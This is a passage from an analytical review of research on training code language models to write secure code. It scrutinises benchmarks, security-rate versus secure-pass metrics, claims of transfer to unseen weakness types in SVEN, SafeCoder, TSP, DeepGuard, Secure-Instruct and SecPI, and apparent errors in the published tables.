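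Sample size probably explains the least, because both teams drew at least 100 programs per scenario in total. They differed more in how they handled duplicates. He and Vechev discarded them, while He and colleagues removed only programs that would not parse or compile. Suppose a model writes the same secure program 90 times and ten different insecure ones. Its security rate is 9% if duplicates are discarded and 90% if they are kept. Neither paper scores its programs both ways, so we can only guess whether this difference inflated or shrank either transfer result.

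## Re-tests that require the code to work and vary the prompt

SVEN and SafeCoder both reached security rates of about 90% on the weakness types used in their training, but those rates don't measure whether the programs work. Researchers who ran such programs found that many fail, and that part of the apparent security gain came from code that no longer worked.

### SVEN with functional tests

In 2024, Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs in Python, C and C++. They adapted the prompts from the two collections that He and Vechev had used and wrote a functional test for each. They had to make some prompts more specific so that the generated code could be tested. For example, they changed an instruction to "unsubscribe" an email address so that it specified deleting the address from the database. They counted a program as secure only if neither CodeQL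 nor a second static analyser, Sonar, reported a flaw.

They ran CodeGen-2.7B alone and with the secure prefix that He and Vechev released, using the same sampling method as the SVEN paper. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

| CodeGuard+, all 91 prompts | Untuned model | With SVEN's prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7% | 71.9% | +18.3 |
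| Programs that work | 49.9% | 43.0% | −6.9 |
| Programs that work and are secure | 26.1% | 29.1% | +3.1 |
| Programs that work but are vulnerable | 23.8% | 13.8% | −10.0 |

For every hundred programs generated with the prefix, ten fewer were working but vulnerable and only three more were working and secure, so seven fewer worked. These are net changes, because nobody tracked individual programs, but they suggest that more than two-thirds of the drop in working, vulnerable code came from programs that no longer worked. A developer who tests everything would still benefit, since about a third of the working programs are vulnerable with the prefix and almost half without it, but would have fewer working programs to choose from.

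The problem also affects the weakness types that SVEN trained on. CodeGuard+ has 33 prompts for those nine types, and on 11 of them the prefix lowered the secure-pass rate even though the security rate stayed the same or rose. One of these 11 prompts tests for cross-site scripting with a web page that greets a user by name. Compared with the untuned model, the prefix raised the security rate on this prompt from 22.8% to 100% but lowered the secure-pass rate from 18% to 4%, because almost none of the programs passed the test for the greeting.

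The largest drop, 74 points, was on the prompt about unsubscribing. With the prefix, the model was more likely to write an unfinished database query, such as:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

This line passes the email address as a separate parameter, which is the fix for SQL injection in SVEN's training data. But the program contains no actual query, so it never deletes the address. A static analyser finds no SQL injection because none is possible. In He and Vechev's tests, the security rate for SQL injection had stayed at 100% however they reworded the prompt, and a program like this one would have counted as secure. In another of Fu and colleagues' examples, the model answers a prompt about contacting a web address with only comments.

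SVEN's training may encourage this, because nothing in the loss checks whether the finished program runs.

Fu and colleagues were promoting their own method, constrained decoding, which forces chosen safe fragments into the output and blocks unsafe ones. Their prompts also differ from those He and Vechev used, so unfamiliar wording could explain some of the loss in functional correctness. But the untuned model had a higher pass rate on the same prompts.

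### Four methods on larger sets of tasks

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), who had no competing method to promote, reached a harsher conclusion a year later in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its prompt until a static analyser stops finding flaws. They used two benchmarks, taking 1,140 general Python tasks from BigCodeBench, which come with unit tests, and 1,201 security tasks from SecCodePLT. The security tasks had no tests, so a language model wrote the test inputs, and the output of each reference program served as the correct answer. All four methods ran on open models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and PromSec also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

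Dai and colleagues first checked which analysers were reliable. CodeQL passed almost every program from both tuned and untuned models, so it couldn't have detected an improvement. They checked a sample of programs by hand and found 21 with a flaw. CodeQL had caught two of these, and two other static analysers, Bandit and Bearer, had caught three and nine. Language models acting as judges caught nearly all 21 but also flagged nearly all the safe programs. They therefore counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all passed it. This test is stricter than CodeQL alone, but it would still miss many flaws, and Bearer raised some false alarms.

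On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec mostly brought the secure-pass rate below that of the untuned model. They also lowered a second measure, which gives partial credit to secure programs that pass only some of their tests. In a typical case, PromSec on GPT-4o raised Bearer's security rate from 64.0% to 68.6% but lowered the share of working programs from 60.4% to 46.2% and the secure-pass rate from 37.7% to 35.6%. Constrained decoding clearly raised the secure-pass rate on two models, but it had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints after scanning the untuned model's output for flaws.

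They also followed individual programs from the untuned model to the treated one. With an open model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 69 programs that had worked but were vulnerable became secure and stopped working when SVEN was applied. These were 47% of the model's working, vulnerable programs. Dai and colleagues read all 69:

- In 52, the code that contained the flaw was missing.
- Six were junk, such as one word repeated over and over.
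- Two still had a flaw that the analysers had missed.
- The remaining nine failed for other reasons, such as a missing import.

SafeCoder did the same to 14% of the working, vulnerable programs, and 12 of its 20 cases were deletions. But these rates depend heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B they were only 3% for SVEN and 1% for SafeCoder.

Many of the programs that broke had been secure. Across the five open models, SVEN broke between 34% and 72% of the BigCodeBench programs that had been working and secure, and SafeCoder broke between 21% and 84%. This looks like general damage to the models' coding ability. Deleting dangerous lines can't account for it, because the analysers had found none in those programs.

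Some of that damage may come from how Dai and colleagues set up the comparison. He and Vechev released prefixes only for other models, so Dai and colleagues probably had to train new ones, and a badly trained prefix would do more harm. SafeCoder retrains the model on ordinary instructions as well as security pairs, so a loss relative to the original model could come from either. The security tasks are also so hard that GPT-4o passes all the tests on only 8.7% of them, which leaves little room for any method to score better or worse. The breakdown also doesn't count the vulnerable programs that a method repaired without breaking, so no one can calculate exactly how much of the security gain came from broken code.

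### Altered prompts

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues tested whether the improvements depend on how the prompt is worded. They audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, using GPT-4o to rewrite the comments in the prompts without changing the tasks. Some comments became informal, beginner-style questions, some prompts lost most of their comments, and one version reversed the security advice. They also gave PromSec prompts padded with unused code.

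The first stage used each method's own measure of security. SVEN's security rate started at 93.7% and fell by 13 points with reversed advice, 9 with beginners' questions and 2 with a single short question. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with reversed advice and by 2 or 3 points with the other changes. These losses are fairly modest, and a model that writes unsafe code when a comment asks for it is arguably following instructions.

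With reversed advice, the security rate of SVEN's vulnerable prefix rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. The rates for both prefixes moved towards the middle, as if unfamiliar wording had weakened the prefixes' influence, which would be expected if they had learned to respond to particular kinds of prompt. If the new comments had simply led the model to write unsafe code, both rates should have fallen.

The second stage used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check that code both works and is secure. Tessa and colleagues generated ten programs for each of 67 code-completion tasks with SVEN and SafeCoder and counted empty outputs as failures.

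| | CodeQL finds no flaw, original prompts | Passes all tests, original prompts | Passes all tests, reversed advice | Passes all tests, beginner's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

PromSec had the best CodeQL score, but 60% of its programs did not run correctly on the original prompts, and 76% did not when the prompts were beginners' questions. SVEN and SafeCoder often produced no output. With beginners' questions, SafeCoder produced output for only 46% of the expected programs.

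Tessa and colleagues' headline figures are higher, at 3% to 17% under altered prompts. They come from a "consensus" measure that is supposed to require every analyser and the unit tests to agree. But the consensus rate is higher than the unit-test rate for every method and kind of prompt, which is impossible if a program must pass the tests to count. The unit-test figures in the table are therefore safer to use.

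Even those figures don't show whether security training made the models better or worse, because the audit has no untuned model for comparison. Low scores are normal on this benchmark. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced CodeSecEval, found that programs passed the security tests much less often than the functional tests with every method it compared.

Some of the tests also seem unfair. One prompt specifies a function that decodes a login token and loads it with cPickle, a Python format for stored objects that can run hidden code when opened. The test supplies a JSON token instead, so a program that follows the prompt will fail. In another case, PromSec's code generated a sound 2048-bit RSA key but failed the test because it lacked the function named in the prompt. The audit is therefore good evidence that a clean CodeQL result is a poor indicator of whether a program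 is usable, but weaker evidence of how much security the methods add.

### Why stable HumanEval scores don't settle the matter

The SVEN and SafeCoder papers did measure whether code worked, but on different tasks from those used to test security. The SVEN paper concluded from HumanEval scores that SVEN "accurately preserves" functional correctness. The SafeCoder paper acknowledged that SVEN trades function for security when adapted to instruction-tuned models. It argued that SafeCoder avoids this trade-off because its general coding scores stay close to those of ordinary instruction tuning.

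Benchmarks like HumanEval contain simple problems that rarely give a model the chance to write a vulnerability. Dai and colleagues note that programs written for them are almost 100% secure without any special training. The problems involve no database queries, so a prefix that has learned to cut queries short can't do so there. The greeting page and the unsubscribe function can therefore fail almost every time while the HumanEval score barely changes.

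SVEN's HumanEval score was also less stable than it looked. With the prefix, the model solved about one-sixth fewer problems than without it. On Fu and colleagues' prompts, it solved about one-seventh fewer. The original paper therefore showed the average loss, but readers could not tell from HumanEval that the loss would be concentrated in certain security tasks, or that broken programs there would raise the security rate.

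### Lost function can look like transfer

Broken code is a particular problem for tests on untrained weakness types. Unlike a specific fix, leaving out the risky operation avoids every kind of flaw, including those absent from the training data. If security fine-tuning made a model somewhat more likely to write unfinished programs, its security rate would rise a little on many unrelated weakness types, just as it would if the model had learned to code more carefully in general.

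SVEN's gains of 23.7 and 8.2 points on untrained types don't establish transfer, because both are gains in the security rate. On CodeGuard+, an 18.3-point gain in the security rate came with a gain of only 3.1 points in the secure-pass rate, so an 8.2-point gain in the security rate could easily come with no gain in the secure-pass rate, or a loss. SafeCoder's flat result on untrained types is more reliable. Lost function usually raises the security rate, so correcting for it would be unlikely to reveal transfer.

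Fu and colleagues report that SVEN's secure-pass rate was 51.1% on the prompts for trained weakness types and 27.9% on the 58 prompts for untrained types, and they conclude that SVEN doesn't generalise. But they don't split the untuned model's results this way, so the results don't show how much SVEN improved on the untrained types, and those prompts may be harder. Across all 91 prompts in this comparison, SVEN raised the secure-pass rate by 2.5 points, so if it gained more than seven points on the trained types, it must have done worse than the untuned model on the untrained ones.

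The same doubt applies to later methods that used the older measures. *SecCoder* (2024), which aims for "generalizable and robust" secure code generation, shows the model a retrieved example before it answers. The paper measured the security rate among programs that compile and tested function separately on HumanEval. *RESCUE* (2025), which proposes a competing retrieval method, tested SecCoder by checking the same programs for both security and function. It found no significant improvement in either the secure-pass rate or the security rate.

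Evaluation practice has since changed. *SEEK* (2026) treats the CodeGuard+ measures as standard, and *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses the secure-pass rate as its main measure and reports SVEN's security rate alongside it. Results from different papers are still hard to compare because, as Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), developers of these methods use incompatible datasets and analysers.

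The secure-pass rate can also mislead, because it rises whenever a model gets better at writing working code. Fu and colleagues changed only how CodeGen-2.7B picks its tokens, from ordinary sampling to beam sampling, which keeps several partial programs going at once. The secure-pass rate rose by 7.7 points, more than twice the gain from SVEN's prefix, while the security rate hardly changed and the secure share of working code fell slightly. A gain like this on an untrained weakness type would have nothing to do with security training. To show transfer, a study therefore needs to compare both the secure-pass rate and the share of programs that work with those of a model given the same training without the security examples.

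## Later training methods and what their held-out tests held out

Researchers published three later methods between October 2025 and June 2026, claiming that the security gains extend beyond the training data. None of the three studies includes the comparison just described, with a model given the same training minus the security examples. The claims also depend on what the training data lacked. A weakness type is "held out" if the researchers deliberately excluded it from training, and the three studies differ considerably in how far they did this.

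### TSP: training at the point where code goes wrong

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, start from the idea that many vulnerabilities result from one bad choice. In C, for example, `strcpy` copies a string without checking that it fits in its destination, while `strncpy` takes a maximum length. Their method, Tree-like Self-Play (TSP), looks for the places in secure programs where such a choice arises and trains the model against the code it would have written there itself.

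1. Chen and colleagues took 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, a public collection of security fixes from 797 projects.
2. A language model marked the "risk nodes" in each function, the lines where a less careful version would introduce a flaw. Two security experts marked a 15% sample by hand, and the model largely agreed with them.
3. The model in training received the task and the secure function up to a risk node, then wrote the rest on its own.
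4. An optimiser made the original function more likely and the model's own version less likely.
5. The updated model wrote new versions, and the cycle repeated.

The loss at a risk node $v$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \log\left(1 + e^{-(f(y) - f(y'_v))}\right), \qquad f(y) = \lambda \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the secure function and $y'_v$ is the model's own version from the risk node onwards. The weights in training are $\theta$, and $\theta_t$ are the earlier weights that produced $y'_v$. The score $f$ is positive if training has made a program more likely than it was before, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this counts. The loss falls as the secure function gains more than the model's own version. The two programs are identical up to the risk node, so that part cancels out and only the code after it affects the training.

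This procedure doesn't check that the model's own version is vulnerable. If the model has written safe code, training still pushes it away from that code and towards the wording of the original. Part of what the model learns from TSP may therefore be the style of the projects in DiverseVul.

### Whether TSP's 40 test types were new

Chen and colleagues trained on C and C++ functions covering 110 CWEs and tested on 150 samples covering 40. They first describe the 40 as "previously unseen" types and later as all the types in CodeQL's standard benchmark. These descriptions could both be true, because DiverseVul covers 150 CWEs and they may have set aside the 40 in CodeQL's list and trained on the other 110. But the paper lists neither group, so readers can't confirm that any particular type was absent from training.

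Even if the training and test sets share no CWE numbers, the same fix could appear in both. Chen and colleagues use the choice between `strcpy` and `strncpy` to illustrate both CWE-120, a copy that ignores the size of its input, and CWE-121, an overflow of a buffer on the stack. If one of these types were in the training set and the other in the test set, the model could pass the "unseen" test by repeating a fix it had learned in training. With 110 of the 150 types used for training, many of the 40 test types were probably closely related to one in the training set.

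The table gives the number of vulnerabilities in each model's code on this test. "Self-play only" is the same kind of training without the risk nodes.

| Vulnerabilities, 150 samples | Untuned model | Plain supervised tuning | Self-play only | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

TSP has the lowest count on every model, including against self-play without risk nodes, so choosing where to train seems to help. The size of the gain is less clear, because Chen and colleagues give the reduction in unseen types as 24.5% in one place and 32% in another. The first figure matches the average of TSP's reductions from the untuned models, which are 47%, 13% and 14%. The second matches the drop from plain tuning to TSP on CodeLlama-7B alone.

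TSP removed four vulnerabilities on one Qwen model and five on the other. Each model generated its code without random sampling, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so differences this small could easily be chance. The CodeLlama-7B result is harder to attribute to chance, since the number of files with a flaw fell from 51 to 27.

Plain tuning raised the number of vulnerabilities from 30 to 58 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the tuned model memorising specific fixes. That could explain why tuning failed to help, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model got so much worse. Tuning also raised the model's success rate on HumanEval from 51.6% to 73.3%, and a model that has become much better at finishing programs may write more code in which a flaw can occur. The 3B Qwen model shows the same pattern, while CodeLlama-7B, which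 did not improve on HumanEval, wrote fewer vulnerabilities after plain tuning.

If that is right, the untuned Qwen models may look safe partly because their C programs are often incomplete. The same could be true of TSP, which left the 7B model's HumanEval score at 55.0%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the 3B model TSP and self-play without risk nodes have almost the same HumanEval score (55.3% and 55.7%), yet TSP has 32 vulnerabilities and self-play without risk nodes has 46. Running the programs would settle the question, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the C and C++ code worked because they found compiling it at scale too difficult. They used a language model to judge its security.

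In the wider C and C++ test, TSP cut leaks of sensitive data through debugging code to 4, from 38 with self-play alone. It did worse than self-play alone on flaws where the mistake and its consequence are far apart, such as use of memory after its release (7 instead of 3) and out-of-bounds reads (16 instead of 11). A general habit of care should help with both kinds of flaw, so TSP seems instead to improve single, local choices.

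### DeepGuard: combining signals from several layers

Huang and colleagues' DeepGuard uses SVEN's training data, 803 pairs covering nine weakness types, but changes where the training signal comes from. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, but only the last layer's vectors directly determine the next token. SVEN and SafeCoder train through that final prediction. Huang and colleagues suspected that earlier layers hold clearer information about vulnerabilities.

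Researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the signal peaked before the last layer and then weakened; the exception, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, showed no drop. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 at layer 9 to 0.33 at the last layer.

For each token, DeepGuard averages the vectors from the model's last four layers, then computes a weighted sum that favours the vectors that best match the average. A small added network, the analyser, uses this sum to rate how secure the token looks, from 0 to 1. Training pushes the fixed program in each pair to score higher than the vulnerable one by a set margin. Two further loss terms keep the model fluent in secure code and close to its original predictions.

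In all four models with an early peak, the peak comes before the last four layers. Combining those four layers still gave a higher secure-pass rate than using the last layer alone, 80.7% compared with 73.8% on Seed-Coder-8B, another open code model.

DeepGuard also steers the model while it writes code. During training, DeepGuard keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, which rises when the token appears in secure code and falls when it appears in vulnerable code. Before the model writes a program, the analyser rates the security of the prompt once. DeepGuard then uses the token scores to make some tokens more likely and others less likely throughout the program, with a stronger effect when the prompt is rated less secure. The favoured tokens include `subprocess` (a Python library for running commands), `NULL` and `if`, and the disfavoured ones include `format`, `os` and `sql`.

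DeepGuard's gains seem to come mostly from steering the model with a fixed list of good and bad tokens. On 18 scenarios for trained weakness types, Seed-Coder-8B had a secure-pass rate of 61.8% before training and 80.7% with DeepGuard. With the steering switched off, the trained model scored 61.5%, so the new weights alone did not improve it. Huang and colleagues ran this check on only one model, and steering without the trained weights might not work either. But because a fixed token list is pattern matching by design, the result is relevant to the doubt Tessa and colleagues raise in their position paper about whether gains in secure code generation reflect security reasoning or syntactic pattern matching.

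### DeepGuard's four excluded types

The held-out test reruns the 12 Copilot scenarios that He and Vechev used for SVEN, with unit tests added from CodeGuard+. The scenarios cover input validation (CWE-20), buffer errors (CWE-119), unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) and file permissions (CWE-732). Huang and colleagues list the trained and excluded types, so readers can easily confirm the exclusion by CWE number.

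The held-out weakness types have CWE numbers that were not in training, but some of their fixes resemble trained ones. Two of the CWE-119 scenarios need the same bounds check as CWE-125, a trained type. The third copies text into a buffer, much like one of the scenarios for CWE-787, also a trained type. The three CWE-502 scenarios come from the set on which SVEN's preference for `safe_` names could have been enough. Only the other six, on input validation and file permissions, have no obvious counterpart in the training data.

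It is also the easier of SVEN's two transfer tests. A larger test was available, since CodeGuard+ has 58 prompts for weakness types outside SVEN's training data.

Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard kept a high secure share of working code on all five models, while SVEN dropped further on some. They name only one of those models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and show the results in a chart without figures in the text. Some caution is sensible because they also write that DeepGuard had the highest secure share on all five models in their main test, but their table shows constrained decoding ahead on both DeepSeek models, by about eight and seven points.

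In the main test, Huang and colleagues treat the secure-pass rate as primary, but for the excluded weakness types they report only the secure share of working code. This comparison shows that the two methods' working programs differ in security on these scenarios, which SVEN's original test could not show. It doesn't show how many programs a user would get that both work and are secure.

### Secure-Instruct: new scenarios, familiar weakness types

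Li and colleagues wanted to cover more weakness types than SafeCoder without searching millions of code changes for real fixes. MITRE's page for each CWE describes the weakness and often gives short examples. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new programs from this material, then checked the programs with CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube.

Li and colleagues built two training sets. For the first, language models wrote deliberately vulnerable programs and then repaired them. The analysers confirmed the flaw in 475 of 1,560 programs, and the repairs gave 856 pairs covering 25 CWEs. For the second, the models wrote secure code directly, producing 15,600 programs covering 44 CWEs. The team trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's method, mixing in ordinary coding tasks, and on the secure programs with plain supervised tuning.

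Li and colleagues' main benchmark, CWEBench, has 93 scenarios covering 44 CWEs, "all without overlap" with the training data, where overlap means similar code. They removed training programs that closely matched a test program and dropped test scenarios taken from MITRE's own examples, but they did not remove weakness types. The larger training set and the benchmark each cover 44 CWEs, and the paper mentions 44 distinct CWEs in the whole study, so the two sets are almost certainly the same. A model trained on the secure programs was therefore tested on new tasks but no new weakness types. The training pairs left out 19 of the 44 CWEs, but the paper doesn't identify them, so the results for the version trained on pairs can't be split into types the pairs covered and types they didn't.

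The appendix does separate trained from untrained weakness types for SafeCoder, which Li and colleagues ran as a baseline. It also gives SafeCoder's security rate on each type. The averages below count each type equally.

| Mean security rate | Untuned model | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, 15,600 secure programs | Secure-Instruct, 856 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, 20 types in SafeCoder's data | 42.9% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 63.1% |
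| CodeLlama-7B, 24 other types | 50.2% | 49.5% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B, 20 types in SafeCoder's data | 47.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B, 24 other types | 55.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 58.0% |

In Li and colleagues' test, SafeCoder gained 24.5 and 17.1 points on weakness types it had trained on, and lost 0.7 and 3.9 points on the rest. The test was larger than He and colleagues' 15 scenarios, and its results agree with their conclusion. They also cast doubt on the one exception He and colleagues found, Mistral-7B's gain of 9.7 points on untrained types. Li and colleagues measured from the untuned model, which should, if anything, have made SafeCoder look better. They were promoting a rival method, but they used the models that He and colleagues had released.

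The averages stayed flat, but results for individual weakness types changed a lot. With SafeCoder, both models improved on unchecked array indexes (CWE-129), which need the same bounds check as the trained type CWE-125. They also improved on memory leaks (CWE-401), where the gain has no such obvious explanation. Both got much worse on format strings (CWE-134), a flaw in which outside text controls how a program prints its output, and Mistral-7B fell from 91% to 1%. CWEBench has only about two scenarios per type, so the result for any single type is weak evidence.

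Li and colleagues also ran CWEval, which, unlike CWEBench, checks whether programs work. With either training set, CodeLlama-7B's secure-pass rate rose from 8.9% to 22.9%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 12.5% to about 18%. CodeGen2-7B, an older code model, stayed near 7.4%, and StarCoder-1B rose from 6.1% to 7.4%. Li and colleagues could test SafeCoder on two models, and it scored slightly below the untuned version of each.

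These gains are real improvements in usable code, but they don't measure transfer, because Li and colleagues didn't exclude CWEval's weakness types from training or separate the results by type. Some of the gain also comes from better general coding skill. Training on the secure programs, which are good answers to instructions as well as security examples, raised CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval score from 25.5% to 35.6%.

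### Wider coverage or better transfer

Secure-Instruct tries to include every weakness type in its training data, while DeepGuard keeps SVEN's nine types and tries to learn more from them. TSP combines parts of both approaches, training on 110 types and making a claim about 40 others.

The evidence that training on a weakness type helps is strongest for CodeLlama-7B. On the 24 types missing from SafeCoder's training data, training on secure programs for all 24 raised the model's security rate by 16.5 points, while SafeCoder had not raised it at all. The same data raised Mistral-7B's rate by only 1.4 points, and the rate fell on some of the types covered. On general buffer errors (CWE-119), it dropped from 93% to 5%. On format strings, it fell to 1%, as it had with SafeCoder.

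Li and colleagues also cut the secure-only set to 865 programs, spread over all 44 weakness types, to match the size of the set of pairs, which covered 25 types. The two versions scored within three points of each other on all four models and were almost equal on average, though the 44-type set should have clearly won if coverage were all that mattered. Either the vulnerable halves of the pairs made up for the missing types, or much of the gain came from good code in general. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the number of types and the use of vulnerable code.

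The best result for transfer is TSP's drop from 64 to 34 vulnerabilities on CodeLlama-7B, but only one phrase in the paper indicates that the weakness types tested were absent from training. On newer models, the drop was four or five vulnerabilities. DeepGuard's advantage over SVEN comes from a small test in which half the scenarios resemble those used in training. The evidence for coverage is better so far, though it comes mostly from one model and a measure that doesn't account for whether the code works.

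Covering more weakness types and languages also costs little. Li and colleagues spent about $2.87 on secure programs for each combination of weakness type and language, or $224 in all. Checking the data limits coverage more than money does. Their pipeline produced no verified pairs for 19 of the 44 types, because it needs a language model that can write the flaw on request and analysers that can recognise it. The method can't reliably supply examples of flaws that the analysers miss, so a developer still depends on transfer for those.

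## SecPI: training a model to reason about security before it codes

SVEN, SafeCoder and the later methods all train a model on programs. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues, including He and Vechev, published SecPI, which trains a reasoning model on both the program and the reasoning that comes before it. The model learns to list the weaknesses that a task could involve and to check its code for each one. This routine is the same for SQL injection as for a buffer overflow, so there is a clearer reason to expect transfer than there was with SVEN. The team trained on one family of weaknesses and tested on another, and reported gains in both directions, but the table containing this result has an error.

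### From ordinary coding problems to security reasoning

SecPI needs no collection of real security fixes. Its data come from ordinary coding problems in four steps:

1. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode-V1, a public set of about 487,000 synthetic coding problems with solutions and tests.
2. A language model read each problem and its solution and listed the CWEs that a plausible solution could contain. The team kept the 1,327 problems with at least one, all of them with solutions in Python.
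3. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solved each problem once. Its prompt told it to identify possible CWEs, write working code, and then make sure that the code contained none of the weaknesses on its list.
4. The student model trained on R1's reasoning and program, but with the security instructions removed from the prompt.

Because of the last step, the student sees a plain request and must reproduce reasoning that R1 wrote only under instruction. It learns to behave as if the instruction were always there, which Wang and colleagues call prompt internalisation. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no masks and no examples of vulnerable programs to avoid. The team seems to have kept all of R1's answers without testing them, since they suggest filtering for quality as future work.

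Most of the problems (71%) are rated easy. The most common labels are uncontrolled recursion (210 problems), path traversal (201), leaking information through error messages (133), weak random numbers (126) and oversized memory allocation (107). Preparing the data and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100 in total.

Before the training, QwQ 32B left the greeting function open to cross-site scripting. When the trained version writes the function in C, it first works out how long the text buffer should be. After rereading the task, it identifies a cross-site scripting risk because a browser will display the message, and it escapes the five characters that have special meaning in HTML.

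### Results on CWEval

Wang and colleagues measured security mainly on CWEval, which tests programs by running them. Peng and colleagues wrote at least two reference programs for each CWEval task, one secure and one vulnerable, and both pass the functional test. This confirms that the flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality. To catch out-of-bounds access in C, the security test compiles the program with a tool that reports illegal memory use while the program runs.

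The CWEval prompts that SecPI's trained models received don't mention security. Peng and colleagues kept CWEval's tasks simple so that a model would usually pass the functional tests before any security training. If fewer programs work after training, the training is therefore probably the cause.

The table gives the results for QwQ 32B, the strongest of the four models. LiveCodeBench is a set of competition-style programming problems not focused on security. The working-programs column is the secure-pass rate divided by the secure share.

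| QwQ 32B | Secure-pass rate | Secure share of working code | Programs that work | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 48.2% | 57.5% | 84% | 59.4% |
| Untrained, general request for secure code | 54.1% | 66.1% | 82% | 57.6% |
| Untrained, SecPI's prompt to list and check CWEs | 60.7% | 77.6% | 78% | 59.4% |
| Trained with SecPI, plain prompt | 62.2% | 87.5% | 71% | 52.6% |

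After training, 14 more of every hundred programs were working and secure, 27 fewer were working but vulnerable, and 13 fewer worked at all. Nearly half of the drop in working but vulnerable code therefore came from lost function. The trade-off was still much better than SVEN's on CodeGuard+, where ten fewer vulnerable programs came with only three more secure ones.

The other three models gained 7.2 to 8.4 points in secure-pass rate and 18.9 to 21.8 in secure share. Their share of working programs fell too, by 5 to 11 points.

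QwQ 32B also lost 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models trained by reinforcement learning, as QwQ 32B was, lose more ability in further training. That fits the 2.1-point gain of Qwen 32B-D, which was trained on R1's output, but it doesn't obviously fit the 7.0-point loss of Qwen 14B-D, which appears to be a smaller model of the same kind. Each LiveCodeBench score comes from one attempt per problem, so differences of a point or two mean little.

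Training raised the secure-pass rate only 1.5 points above what the untrained model reached with SecPI's own prompt, and the prompt did not lower the model's LiveCodeBench score. A developer who controls the prompt could therefore get most of the benefit without training. SecPI's practical advantage is that users who know nothing about security also benefit. The comparison is more informative about transfer. The prompt is short and mentions no particular weakness, yet it raised the secure share by 20 points, so QwQ 32B must already have been able to avoid many of these flaws.

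### Training on one family of weaknesses and testing on the other

Wang and colleagues sorted the weakness types by hand into two families. The injection family has 27 types, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) and improper input validation (CWE-20). The memory-safety family has 15, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, null pointers, integer overflow and oversized memory allocation. They trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose listed types all belonged to one family, then tested it on the CWEval tasks for the other.

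This split is stricter than any in the earlier studies. The two families need different fixes, so a model that had learned only specific fixes should have gained nothing. Some of CWEval's memory tasks are also in C, while all the training problems are in Python, which manages memory automatically. The "memory-safety" problems in the training data are therefore probably more about oversized allocations and endless loops than about writing past the end of a buffer.

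The published figures can't all be correct. In the table, the secure-pass rate on memory-safety tasks after injection training is 73.3% and the secure share is 51.3%, but the secure-pass rate can never exceed the secure share. The figures for the opposite direction, 89.3% and 68.8%, have the same problem. The gain in secure-pass rate on memory-safety tasks is 8.9 points in the table but 9.9 in the abstract. Wang and colleagues repeat the 9.9 on their research group's website, which cites only the preprint.

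The most likely explanation is that the two rows of scores were swapped, while the gains beside them stayed in the right rows. The next table shows the results on that assumption, with the "before" figures calculated by subtracting the gains from the scores.

| QwQ 32B, rows of scores exchanged | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on injection, tested on memory safety: secure-pass rate | 42.4% | 51.3% | +8.9 |
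| Trained on injection, tested on memory safety: secure share | 47.3% | 73.3% | +26.0 |
| Trained on memory safety, tested on injection: secure-pass rate | 44.0% | 68.8% | +24.8 |
| Trained on memory safety, tested on injection: secure share | 50.0% | 89.3% | +39.3 |

With the scores swapped, the share of programs that work falls from 90% to 70% on memory safety and from 88% to 77% on injection, similar to the fall from 84% to 71% on CWEval as a whole. If the gains had been swapped too, the share would have risen from 39% to 70% on memory safety and from 46% to 77% on injection, unlike any other SecPI result. The reconstruction fits well, but only Wang and colleagues can confirm it.

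SecPI contains other errors, which are a reason not to rely on any single figure. It gives the number of CWEs in the training data as 78 in one place and 100 in another, and names two different models as the filter. The secure-pass rate is 63.2% in an ablation table but 62.2% elsewhere. Another table lists a loss of 10.6 points for a model that fell from 53.2% to 46.8% on LiveCodeBench, a drop of 6.4 points.

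If the reconstruction is right, the gain on memory safety is modest. Of every hundred programs, about 29 fewer were working and vulnerable, nine more were working and secure, and 20 fewer worked overall. The proportional loss of working programs is about the same as with SVEN's prefix. The gain on injection is far more convincing, with 25 more working and secure programs per hundred and 11 fewer working overall.

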